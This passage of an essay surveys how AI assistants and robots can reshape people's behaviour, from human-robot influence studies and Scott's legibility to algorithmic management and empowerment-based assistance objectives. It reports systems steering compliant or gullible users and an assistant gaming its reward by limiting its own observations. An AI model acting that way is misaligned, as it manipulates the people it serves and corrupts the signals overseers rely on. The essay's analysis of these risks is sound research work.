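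Here the influence plausibly helped people do better at the game. Hong and colleagues call this influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent with the wrong objective could use the same methods to make people do worse. The experiment also shows that a developer could train a system to use manipulative strategies without first trying them on anyone. Ordinary records of people working together might be enough.

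### Giving way to stubborn people

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that steers people only if they seem willing to be steered. It estimates each person's adaptability, α. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) illustrates α with a person and a robot carrying a table. If the person is turning the table clockwise and the robot is turning it counterclockwise, α is the probability that the person will switch to the robot's direction at the next step. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches immediately.

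In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step on which it appeared to disagree with the person. It therefore held out for the better bottle only if the person was likely to give in within about three steps, and otherwise did what the person wanted.

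Of the 16 people who used this robot, 9 were directing it to its preferred bottle by the third and last trial, and 12 did so at least once. With a robot that simply followed instructions, only 2 of 17 people ever switched to that bottle. People trusted this robot more than one that always ignored them, and not significantly less than the one that followed instructions, although the study could have missed a moderate difference with groups this small. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results from experiments on carrying objects and on social navigation.

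The researchers asked each person which bottle she would like first and then programmed the robot to favour the other, so the robot's preferred bottle wasn't actually better. They meant this to represent cases where the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as that one bottle is too heavy. But the robot would have steered people just as effectively if its information had been wrong. It also singles out compliant people and leaves stubborn people alone, much as the assistant trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings singled out gullible users.

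### When people push back

Unlike scripted partners, people adapt to a robot's attempts to influence them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested existing methods on people driving near a simulated autonomous car that was trying to slow them down. The methods worked at first, but over repeated encounters, people in the online study learned to ignore the car, and those who came to the laboratory learned to anticipate and avoid it. Xie and colleagues had described the same problem in their roadworks example.

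*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three controllers for a car that has to merge in front of a human driver. One was designed only to influence the driver, one to be trusted, and one to adapt its influence over time. Drivers took advantage of the trustworthy car, which openly gave way to them. The adaptive car got drivers to yield as effectively as the influence-only car, and they trusted it somewhat more. Its median trust rating was 3, compared with 2 for the influence-only car and 5 for the trustworthy car. Lasting influence on real people seems possible, at least within one study, but the drivers noticed it and didn't like it much.

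### Who chooses the convention

Wang and colleagues defend stabilizing as a way to form conventions. Their simulations mostly involve equally good strategies that a partner might switch between for no particular reason. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but everyone benefits when a country picks one. If a robot helps its partner settle on a rule like this, both save effort without giving anything up.

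The difficulty is that real alternatives are rarely equal for both sides. Consider a warehouse worker who can hand boxes to a robot from the left or the right, with invented scores for how well each arrangement suits them:

| Arrangement | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| They keep switching | 4 | 4 |
| Always from the left | 9 | 6 |
| Always from the right | 6 | 9 |

The worker and the robot both do better with either convention than with none. A stability reward is the same for both conventions, while a task reward that counts only the robot's column is higher for the right. The worker then ends up with 6, so the robot has made her job easier than it was, but she could have had 9.

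Ease of control can also determine where a robot steers its partner. In one of Wang and colleagues' circle games, the partner's nearby positions were unstable and a more distant one was stable, so the robot learned to keep its partner at the distant one. Wang and colleagues tried only one such unequal setting and recommend more research on strategies that benefit the robot and its partner differently.

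A convention also suits some activities better than others. Hardly anyone wants to vary which side of the road they drive on, but a cook may well want different dinners. A robot that treats her switching as indecision will try to stop her from doing something she values.

Once a person has settled into a convention, her behaviour can look like a preference. In the last trial with the bottles, 9 of 16 people pushed the joystick towards the bottle they hadn't chosen. A system that inferred what people want from those joystick movements alone would conclude that they had wanted that bottle all along.

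## States and employers that make people fit their records

Governments were making people easier to keep track of long before they had software that could learn. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott described how they did it. His central concept is legibility, the degree to which people and their activities fit the categories an institution can record. In his cases, officials record a simplified version of the world and then change the world to match their records.

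Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) restates the argument using the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each town names the road after where it leads. But other nearby towns have a Durham Road too, so an ambulance dispatcher wouldn't know which one a caller meant. On state maps the road is Route 77, which is unambiguous to a stranger but doesn't indicate where the road leads.

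### Surnames, forests and windows

Until at least the 14th century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. Neighbours added a trade, a place or a father's name when they needed to tell two people apart, and children usually didn't inherit these additions. This worked well in a village, but a tax official from elsewhere couldn't reliably find anyone without local help.

In 1427 Florence tried to record the name, wealth, residence, land and age of everyone it ruled. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. In his essay, Scott uses these figures to measure how far the state's administration reached. The census failed, largely because people understood its purpose and stalled. In the 17th and 18th centuries, Western states made permanent surnames a condition of citizenship. Tax rolls, property deeds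 and marriage certificates depended on them.

The registers then became accurate because people had taken names that fit the records. Some local knowledge disappeared. "Baker" had once identified the man who baked, but his great-grandson inherited the name even if he had a different trade.

Forestry followed a similar course in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. Foresters sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class and counted the trees in sample plots. From these figures and assumed growth rates, they calculated the largest harvest the forest could sustain. Their tables left out the fodder, thatch, fruit, kindling and medicines that local people took from the forest.

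The foresters then planted forests to suit the tables, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. If the five size classes had been equally common in the old forest, the class of a randomly chosen tree would have had an entropy of about 2.3 bits. In a plantation where every tree is roughly the same size, the entropy is almost zero. Forecasting became easier because the trees varied less.

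For nearly a century the plantations gave steady yields at low cost, but then growth fell steeply. Clearing away underbrush and dead wood had reduced the plants, insects and animals that built up the soil, and the uniform trees were more vulnerable to disease and storms. The forest is Scott's best-known example, but surnames are the closer parallel to a person using an assistant, because people responded to a rule, whereas the foresters replaced the trees.

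People can also respond to a rule in ways that make the record less accurate. France taxed doors and windows from the Revolution until 1917. Assessors could estimate the size of a house by walking around it and counting its openings, so peasants built and renovated their houses to have as few as possible. If ten openings normally meant 100 square metres and a family bricked up four, the assessor would have estimated 60 square metres. The state could raise the rate to recover the lost revenue, but Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

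Whether a rule makes people more legible depends on what they gain by matching the record. People had a reason to keep a fixed surname because it got them a valid deed, but a tax on windows gave owners a reason to have fewer windows than the record expected. The expected window count was a performative prediction, meaning one that affects what it predicts, and it made itself wrong in the same way as a forecast of clear roads that draws enough drivers to cause a jam.

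### Objections to Scott

Illegibility can protect people from the state without protecting them from local powers. In a reply published in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong describes the late Roman landlord Flavius Apion, whose hired soldiers beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian objected to landlords using his soldiers as private enforcers but could do little to stop them, partly because Apion also ran his bureaucracy. DeLong doubts that the tenants felt freer for being distant from the emperor.

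Another economist, Donald Boudreaux, argues in *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that standard names and measures let strangers trade and exchange ideas over long distances, and may have contributed to the Industrial Revolution. This is a serious objection, and the ambulance example supports it, because someone bleeding on Route 77 is better off when the road has a standard name.

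The political theorist Jacob Levy argues in a letter to Cato Unbound (2010) that Scott's planners reshape society to make it more knowable, and that they often succeed in learning what they need for their own purposes. This corrects an easy misreading of Scott, that planners fail because they can't know enough. On Levy's reading, a legibility project can meet its own targets and still do damage that the targets don't cover.

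Another weakness is that Scott's book is explicitly about schemes that failed, so it can't show how often standardization goes wrong. Even the plantations worked as their owners intended for several generations.

### Work rearranged for the computer

Scott's essay extends the argument to large firms, with the difference that a firm's simplifications have to pay. The computer scientist Philip Agre worked out how this happens in computerized workplaces. Agre, in *Surveillance and capture* (1994), contrasts two models of privacy. The surveillance model is the familiar one, with Big Brother watching people who carry on as they were. In the *capture* model, an organization rearranges the activity itself so that a computer can track it in real time. Agre describes a cycle of five steps:

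1. **Analysis:** someone studies an activity and divides it into a fixed set of basic actions.
2. **Articulation:** they specify how these actions can follow one another, much as a grammar specifies how words can.
3. **Imposition:** managers get people to carry out the activity in those units.
4. **Instrumentation:** people or machines record each unit as it happens.
5. **Elaboration:** managers store, audit and combine the records, and may redesign the activity again.

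Suppose an agency gives its home carers an app with five buttons: arrive, wash, meal, medication and leave. One carer used to talk with her client over lunch, which is how she noticed he was becoming confused. The app has no button for talking, and her manager asks about long meals. She now serves lunch, presses "meal" and moves on.

An auditor who compared her log with her visits would find hardly any mistakes, because she has rearranged her work to match the log's five buttons. The conversation is now missing from the visit as well as from the log. So when people have to work in the categories of a record, its accuracy is weak evidence that the categories were right.

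### Measure, score, assign, discipline

In algorithmic management, software does part of a supervisor's job and attaches consequences to the captured record. The standard review, *Algorithms at Work* (2020) by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, sorts employers' methods into six kinds. Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating their behaviour, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. The review doesn't estimate how strongly each method changes behaviour.

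A delivery platform can make a courier more predictable by scoring how often she accepts orders. Suppose she accepts 70 of every 100 and refuses the ones that would take her along a fast road in the dark. The app records her answers and gives her a score of 70%. The platform then starts assigning fewer orders to couriers who score below 90%, which works as a punishment. She begins accepting 20 of the 30 orders she used to refuse, and the entropy of her answer to the next offer falls from 0.88 bits to 0.47. The platform can now plan its deliveries more reliably, but her new score doesn't distinguish the orders she wanted from those she was afraid to turn down.

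Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that workers interviewed around the world said bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. Others described waiting for orders, unpaid, for 30 to 50% of their working hours. A system that pays per delivery doesn't count that time as work. A courier who earns €12 for each hour of deliveries but spends 40% of her time waiting earns €7.20 for each hour she is logged in.

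Human Rights Watch also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. A study by the Technical University of Dresden found that German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year on the job. Neither study, as Human Rights Watch reports it, compared similar couriers under a human dispatcher, so it's unclear how much the algorithms contributed to these bad working conditions. The interviews are somewhat better evidence of a cause, but they are people's own accounts, collected by an advocacy organization.

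Warehouses can measure work in seconds. In December 2023, the French data protection authority fined the company that runs Amazon's warehouses in France over its use of data from workers' handheld scanners, a decision that Amazon disputed. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Others recorded pauses of one to ten minutes, and of ten minutes or more. A pause looks the same in this data whether the worker was resting, waiting for a jammed conveyor or helping a colleague with a heavy box. The authority was concerned that workers might have to justify every interruption. It was applying privacy law, so it didn't measure whether workers stopped helping one another.

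### Scores that workers can't see into

Workers can fit a record only if they know its criteria. Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) examines what happens when they don't, using more than three years of interviews, archival data and his observations as a registered user of a large freelance platform. The platform had replaced a transparent rating with one whose criteria it kept secret, to distinguish freelancers more meaningfully.

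The freelancers still felt controlled by the score but couldn't work out how to satisfy it. Some experimented with ways to raise it, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their response depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had already dropped. Rahman's evidence is detailed, but it comes from one platform and has no comparison group, so it can't establish how much the secrecy reduced freelancers' activity.

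His findings complicate the link between control and legibility. Freelancers who experiment become harder to predict, at least for a while, but those who cut back may become easier to predict, even though the score didn't show them what to do.

Workers also learn to satisfy a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015). Drivers could earn a guaranteed hourly payment if they stayed online and accepted nearly every request. Some took breaks without losing the guarantee by parking among other drivers' cars, where a request was likely to go to someone else. The company's data showed these drivers as available, with excellent acceptance rates, while they were on a break.

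Kellogg and colleagues call organized forms of such resistance "algoactivism". Parking tricks make a worker's record look better but make it a worse guide to what the company wants to know about the worker. The company may respond by measuring something else, such as a driver's distance from the nearest competitor, which starts Agre's cycle again.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union regulated some of these practices in 2024 with its Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers digital labour platforms, which organize paid work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Most ordinary warehouses seem to fall outside that definition.

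National law must presume that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. It is then up to the platform to prove otherwise. The rules on monitoring apply to self-employed workers too:

| Subject | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Data | Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union |
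| Disclosure | Platforms must tell workers what they monitor, which main parameters feed into automated decisions, and how much each one counts |
| Suspension | A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| Review | Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks |
| Evaluation | At least every two years, platforms must assess how automated decisions affect workers |

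The directive also forbids platforms to use these systems to put "undue pressure" on workers, but this protection covers only those with an employment relationship. The directive doesn't ban scores or automated assignment, so a platform can still give fewer orders to couriers who refuse many, provided it explains what it is doing and meets the other requirements.

Disclosing the criteria should help people like Rahman's freelancers, who suffered from not knowing them, but it would also help workers fit those criteria. A courier who learns that her acceptance rate counts twice as much as her speed knows which habit to change. Disclosure is fairer than secrecy, but it may well make workers more predictable, so it doesn't by itself remove the incentive to reshape them.

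Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that all but four of the 27 member states had missed the directive's deadline the day before. The Hungarian news site 444.hu, in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. It adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Human Rights Watch found that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November.

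Adopting a law doesn't guarantee workers much protection straight away. Lithuania's parliament voted only on 1 December, and tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams* reports that the country will not impose fines until 2028. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that Estonia adopted only the minimum the directive requires, after lobbying by platforms such as Bolt and Wolt. Estonia's law requires platforms to tell workers whether declining orders reduces their future offers. The European Commission can take states that missed the deadline to court, and the court can fine them, but employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

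### How far the precedent applies to assistants

An assistant that scores itself on a simplified record of its user is in much the same position as the care agency. Its record can become more accurate because the user has given something up, as when the man in the brain-controlled wheelchair stopped asking for two of his rooms. The record won't show this loss if it never had a category for it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to force. States made surnames a condition of citizenship, and a platform can cut off someone's income. Most people can switch off a text suggestion or ignore a chatbot, so an assistant that irritates its user may lose her. This protects users only if they can easily stop using the assistant. An employee whose company lets her book leave only through an assistant is in nearly the same position as the courier, and a disabled person may have no way to turn on the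 lights without one.

The other large difference is that a learned assistant doesn't need fixed categories. Scott's officials needed a single name for each road because one office had to deal with thousands of roads. A learned assistant could understand "the Guilford Road" from a caller in Durham and "the Durham Road" from one in Guilford, and send the ambulance to Route 77 in either case, so nobody would have to change how they talk. If software can handle local variety this easily, much of the old reason for eliminating it disappears.

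But software that avoids fixed units is harder to design. Agre (2001) warned that mobile devices that respond to a person's surroundings face difficult design tradeoffs when they depart from the capture model. A home assistant that has to guess from footsteps and half-finished sentences whether someone is cooking will often be wrong. Its designers could improve the guesses with better inference, or they could get the user to announce "start cooking" every evening. The second option, which is Agre's imposition step, is probably less work for the designers.

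A state's categories push people towards a common standard, and a language model that many people share can do something similar to their writing. An assistant with a separate model of each user could score well without making users more alike, by keeping each one close to her own past, with the same breakfast, the same route and the same three friends to call. Users might then do fewer things while staying as different from each other as ever, and a survey that measured only homogenization would not detect the change.

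A personal model can also make pressure more precise, and people can't easily organize against a rule that is different for each of them. France's window tax applied the same rule to every house, so neighbours could discuss it and brick up the same windows. The chatbot that learned to encourage only gullible simulated users would have shown nothing wrong to someone outside that group.

The foresters chose to plant straight rows, and a platform's managers choose to punish refusals, so a court can ask them why. But a learned assistant may discourage a habit without anyone intending it, because doing so happened to raise its score in training, and its developers may not know. The directive requires a platform to disclose the main parameters behind its decisions, but a company using a large neural network could list every kind of data the system receives and still be unable to tell a user which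 of her habits the system was rewarding.

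## How an assistant estimates a person's empowerment

The systems described so far are scored on how well they predict, please or steer people. A designer could instead score an assistant on how much its user can achieve through her own actions, which wouldn't require knowing what she wants.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly guesses B and opens that door instead. A robot that considers what she could do opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not add to her options, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

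### Counting possible outcomes

Researchers call this quantity empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), borrowed the mathematics from communication theory. They treat an agent's actions as a message and what it senses afterwards as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, in bits:

empowerment = max *I*(actions; later state)

Here *I* is mutual information, and the maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

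In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the same researchers work this out for an agent on an endless grid. At each step, the agent can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells.

| Steps | Possible sequences of actions | Cells it can end in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

Nothing on this grid happens by chance, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Most of the 3,125 sequences don't increase empowerment because they end in the same cells as others.

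An immovable box blocks some cells and lowers the agent's five-step empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each final position of the box counts as a different outcome. But if the agent can't see the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits, so the choice of what the sensors record determines which kinds of influence count.

Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Ten steps on the grid already allow almost 10 million action sequences, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) estimated empowerment from a sample of them in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*.

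The capacity also differs from the influence someone actually exerts. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker who stays on a summit, where many trails begin, with one who sets off down different trails. The hiker who stays has high *potential* empowerment, which is the capacity, while the one who sets off has high *effective* empowerment, which depends on the actions a person takes.

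### AvE: simulating random actions

AvE, or Assistance via Empowerment, estimates how much a person could do by simulating random actions from her current situation and measuring how varied the results are. It adds this estimate, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward.

Du and colleagues first tested it on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know her goal. It ran 1,000 random simulations and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. These are the results when four blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid:

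| Assistant | How often she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the person's actual goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no more evidence about what she wanted, so the block stayed there. Assistants that increased her empowerment avoided this failure, but they were slower than assistants that correctly inferred her goal.

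Counting end states doesn't work for a spacecraft that can drift to any position, so for the game Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues used the variance of the end positions of ten random flights. Variance is only a rough substitute for counting. Suppose one craft can reach two spots, 5 metres to the left and 5 metres to the right, while another can also reach the nine spots between them, spaced a metre apart. If random flights end at each spot equally often, the variance is 25 for the first craft and 10 for the second, even though the second has more places to land. Gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving the pilot more control. The researchers acknowledge that the measure assumes noise is low and similar everywhere.

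It still helped real players. Twenty people each played 50 games with a copilot trained to increase this variance and 50 with one trained without that goal. Both copilots could override the player's commands, and neither could see the landing site. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the first and 17% with the second. They also rated their control over the craft higher with the first (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), though this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. Players said the copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their sideways control.

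When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. This is consistent with an objective that rewards having options, since a craft has few left once it has landed.

### Effective empowerment: learning from real actions

Random actions may be a poor guide to what a particular person can do, so Myers, Ellis and colleagues estimate effective empowerment from the actions that person takes (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, 2024). They measure the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a randomly chosen later time, and train the assistant to maximize the total over time, giving less weight to later amounts. Reddy and colleagues trained their mouse interface with a related reward that covered only one step ahead.

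For each action, the estimate compares two probabilities of the state that followed:

log [P(later state | current state, her action) / P(later state | current state)]

Suppose a woman in a cluttered hallway heads for the kitchen or the garden equally often, and gets where she meant to go nine times in ten. When she heads for the kitchen and arrives there, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.85 bits. When she ends up in the garden instead, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, and its logarithm is −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits. If the assistant clears the hallway so that she always gets where she meant to go, the average rises to 1 bit.

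Calculating these probabilities directly is impractical when the state is, say, an image of a whole kitchen. The method instead trains neural networks to produce three *representations*, which are lists of numbers:

- **φ** summarizes what is likely to follow, given the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- **φ′** does the same without the person's action.
- **ψ** summarizes a later state.

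The training is contrastive. The networks receive a batch of recorded moments and the later states that followed them, and they learn to match each moment with its own future rather than with the futures of other moments. The score for a match is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. After enough training, φ·ψ approximates the logarithm of how much likelier a future is than usual, given the person's action, and φ′·ψ approximates the same thing without it. Subtracting one from the other gives the log ratio above, apart from a constant that doesn't affect what the assistant learns. The reward is therefore

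*r* = (φ − φ′)·ψ

The program then records the person and the assistant acting together, updates the representations on those recordings, trains the assistant on the resulting reward, and repeats these steps. If the person's habits change, the next round's estimate changes too.

### What the theorem guarantees

More influence isn't necessarily what a person wants, so Myers and colleagues proved a link between effective empowerment, *E*, and the average reward *J* that the person earns:

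√*E* ≤ (β/e) × *J*

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she picks the better of two actions. For a given β, quadrupling *E* doubles the minimum value of *J*. The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational, so her probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected reward.
- Her goals come from a uniform distribution, which favours no state over any other.
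- Every state has some chance of occurring eventually.
- The assistant looks far enough ahead.

Far enough in the future, a person's situation depends on her goal and no longer on any single action. An action can therefore carry information about the distant future only by revealing her goal. If all her actions were worth about the same to her, she would choose almost at random and reveal nothing about it. So if her actions are informative, some of them must be worth a good deal to her.

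This guarantees only a minimum, so an assistant could raise *E* while leaving her actual reward unchanged. The assumption about goals is also unrealistic, since most people want some outcomes, such as a hot meal, more often than others, such as an onion on the floor. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of goals would need a correction term. Ji and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for potential empowerment when the number of states is finite, but showed that it can fail if some goals are more likely than others. It can also fail when states vary continuously, because a state with very high empowerment may then be nearly useless for pursuing a new goal.

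### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues tried their method on the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With five or more, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. A version that maximized only the current step's reward, without looking ahead, did far worse than the full method.

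They also tested it in the cooking game *Overcooked*, with a partner program that imitated recorded human players. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

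In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. These are good results for an assistant that never learned what the dishes were worth. But the experiments used only simulated partners, and the researchers caution that real people may behave differently.

They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the reward. For example, suppose a home robot can choose whether to look out of the window. If it doesn't look, its owner picking up an umbrella predicts a wet street an hour later, so the action seems to influence the weather. If it does look, it already expects rain, and seeing the umbrella doesn't improve its prediction. The robot would therefore get more reward by not looking. This could happen because mutual information measures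 association, whether or not one thing causes the other. Klyubin and colleagues had pointed out that capacity avoids this problem, since it assumes complete freedom to choose the actions.

Perhaps the main risk, according to Myers and colleagues, is that empowerment may conflict with the person's goals. For example, having a child limits a family's choices about where to go on holiday, but people wouldn't want an assistant that discourages them from having children.

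### Empower: finishing the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to a programming assistant called Empower. Programming assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Empower is meant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

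To create training examples, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of what came next. They kept the longest continuation whose total surprise stayed below a threshold η:

−log P(continuation | program so far) < η

Then they trained the assistant to produce exactly that continuation. Suppose a programmer has typed `for`, which begins a loop, and the program continues like this:

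| Next piece | Its probability | Probability of the whole continuation | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 98% | 98% | 0.03 bits |
| `in` | 99% | 97% | 0.04 bits |
| `range(` | 94% | 91% | 0.13 bits |
| `n` | 60% | 55% | 0.87 bits |

With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to write `i in range(` and let the programmer decide how many times the loop runs.

Ellis and colleagues justify the rule by noting that the mutual information between the next piece of text and the future can't exceed the entropy of that piece. Predictable text therefore gives its writer little effective empowerment, so she loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always give her much empowerment either, since the name of a temporary variable may be hard to guess and still make no difference to the program. The rule also adds up the surprise of successive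 pieces, so a run of pieces that are each 98% predictable would end after ten, even if the writer had no decision to make there.

The researchers tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. When Gemma-3-27B was the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant, the programmer solved 17.6% of problems with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative. With a different model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. A high acceptance rate was again a poor sign of usefulness in that second test. The programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to very short ones, compared with 32% of Empower's, but solved only 15.6% of problems with the untrained assistant.

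The same language model generated the "human" programs in the training data and later simulated the programmer, so the simulation results may overstate how well Empower would anticipate a real person.

Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant for up to 15 minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which:

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
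| People who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

All the tested differences were statistically significant except the one in relevance. Empower's acceptance rate was higher, but these averages imply that each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. People may simply have liked being interrupted less often and with less text. An untrained assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions would have been a better comparison.

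The version people tried was also much less cautious than the one used in simulation. Its threshold was 4 instead of 0.32, so it learned from continuations with a total probability as low as about 6%, instead of 80%. The researchers chose this threshold after a pilot study. They report what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether Empower helped people solve the problem.

### How much a habit changes each estimate

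Suppose the hallway is now clear, and the woman who used to choose evenly starts going to the kitchen nine times in ten.

| Estimate | She chooses evenly | She chooses the kitchen nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| AvE, counting outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Empower's surprise when she chooses the kitchen | 1 bit | 0.15 bits |

AvE simulates random choices, so her habit doesn't affect its estimate. Effective empowerment falls by more than half, although she could still go to the garden whenever she liked. The last row is for a language model assumed to have learned her habit. Below the threshold of 0.32 bits, an assistant trained with Empower's rule would start taking her to the kitchen without waiting for her to choose.

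The published version of Empower couldn't adapt to her like this. Its training examples were fixed in advance, so its only information about a particular programmer comes from what is already in her file. Of the three methods, only the one by Myers and colleagues keeps revising its estimate as the person's behaviour changes.

### Newer proposals

Some newer papers question whether influence is the right thing to measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores people's limited rationality and whether they reach their goals, and that it gives no way to weigh one person's empowerment against another's.

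*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested assistants in 110 simulated layouts that each included a user and a bystander. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of those 106, but it lowered the user's reward.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing empowerment may prefer to give people influence over things they don't care about. For example, a screen that offers 1,024 wallpaper patterns provides 10 bits of empowerment, while a switch that can light any one of four rooms provides 2 bits. The assistant would choose the screen even for someone who only wanted to see where she was going. In the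 paper's simulations, which excluded such cases, empowerment and the ability to reach goals were still only loosely related.

This newer work consists of theory and simulations, and no published study seems to have followed people using an empowerment-maximizing assistant over repeated sessions. Sharma and colleagues, who use "empowerment" in a different sense, recommend studying several sessions together because an assistant's effects on a person may compound.

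## Whether the estimate rewards narrowing what a person does

An assistant rewarded for a person's empowerment could increase its reward by giving her actions more effect or by changing which actions she takes. Her action repertoire is the set of distinct things she does in a given situation. No published study seems to have examined whether an empowerment estimate would reward an assistant for shrinking that repertoire. The calculations below use the published formulas to answer this question for simple situations. They involve invented people, so they show what the formulas reward, not what any assistant has done.

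Ellis and colleagues write effective empowerment as a difference between two entropies:

effective empowerment = H(action) − H(action | outcome)

The first term, H(action), rewards varied actions, and the second, H(action | outcome), penalizes outcomes that don't reveal which action led to them. An assistant could raise the total by making the user's behaviour less varied, if H(action | outcome) fell by more than H(action). Reducing her to a single action would never raise the total, because both entropies would be zero. This is the case for the frustrated user in Reddy and colleagues' warning, who always gives the same command.

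### Actions with unreliable results

On her evening walk, a woman can head for the park, head for the river, or let the dog choose, with either place equally likely. An observer who finds her at the park can't be sure whether she or the dog chose it.

| Her habit | H(action) | H(action given outcome) | Effective empowerment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 1.585 bits | 0.918 bits | 0.667 bits | 1 bit |
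| Park or river, equally often | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always the park | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

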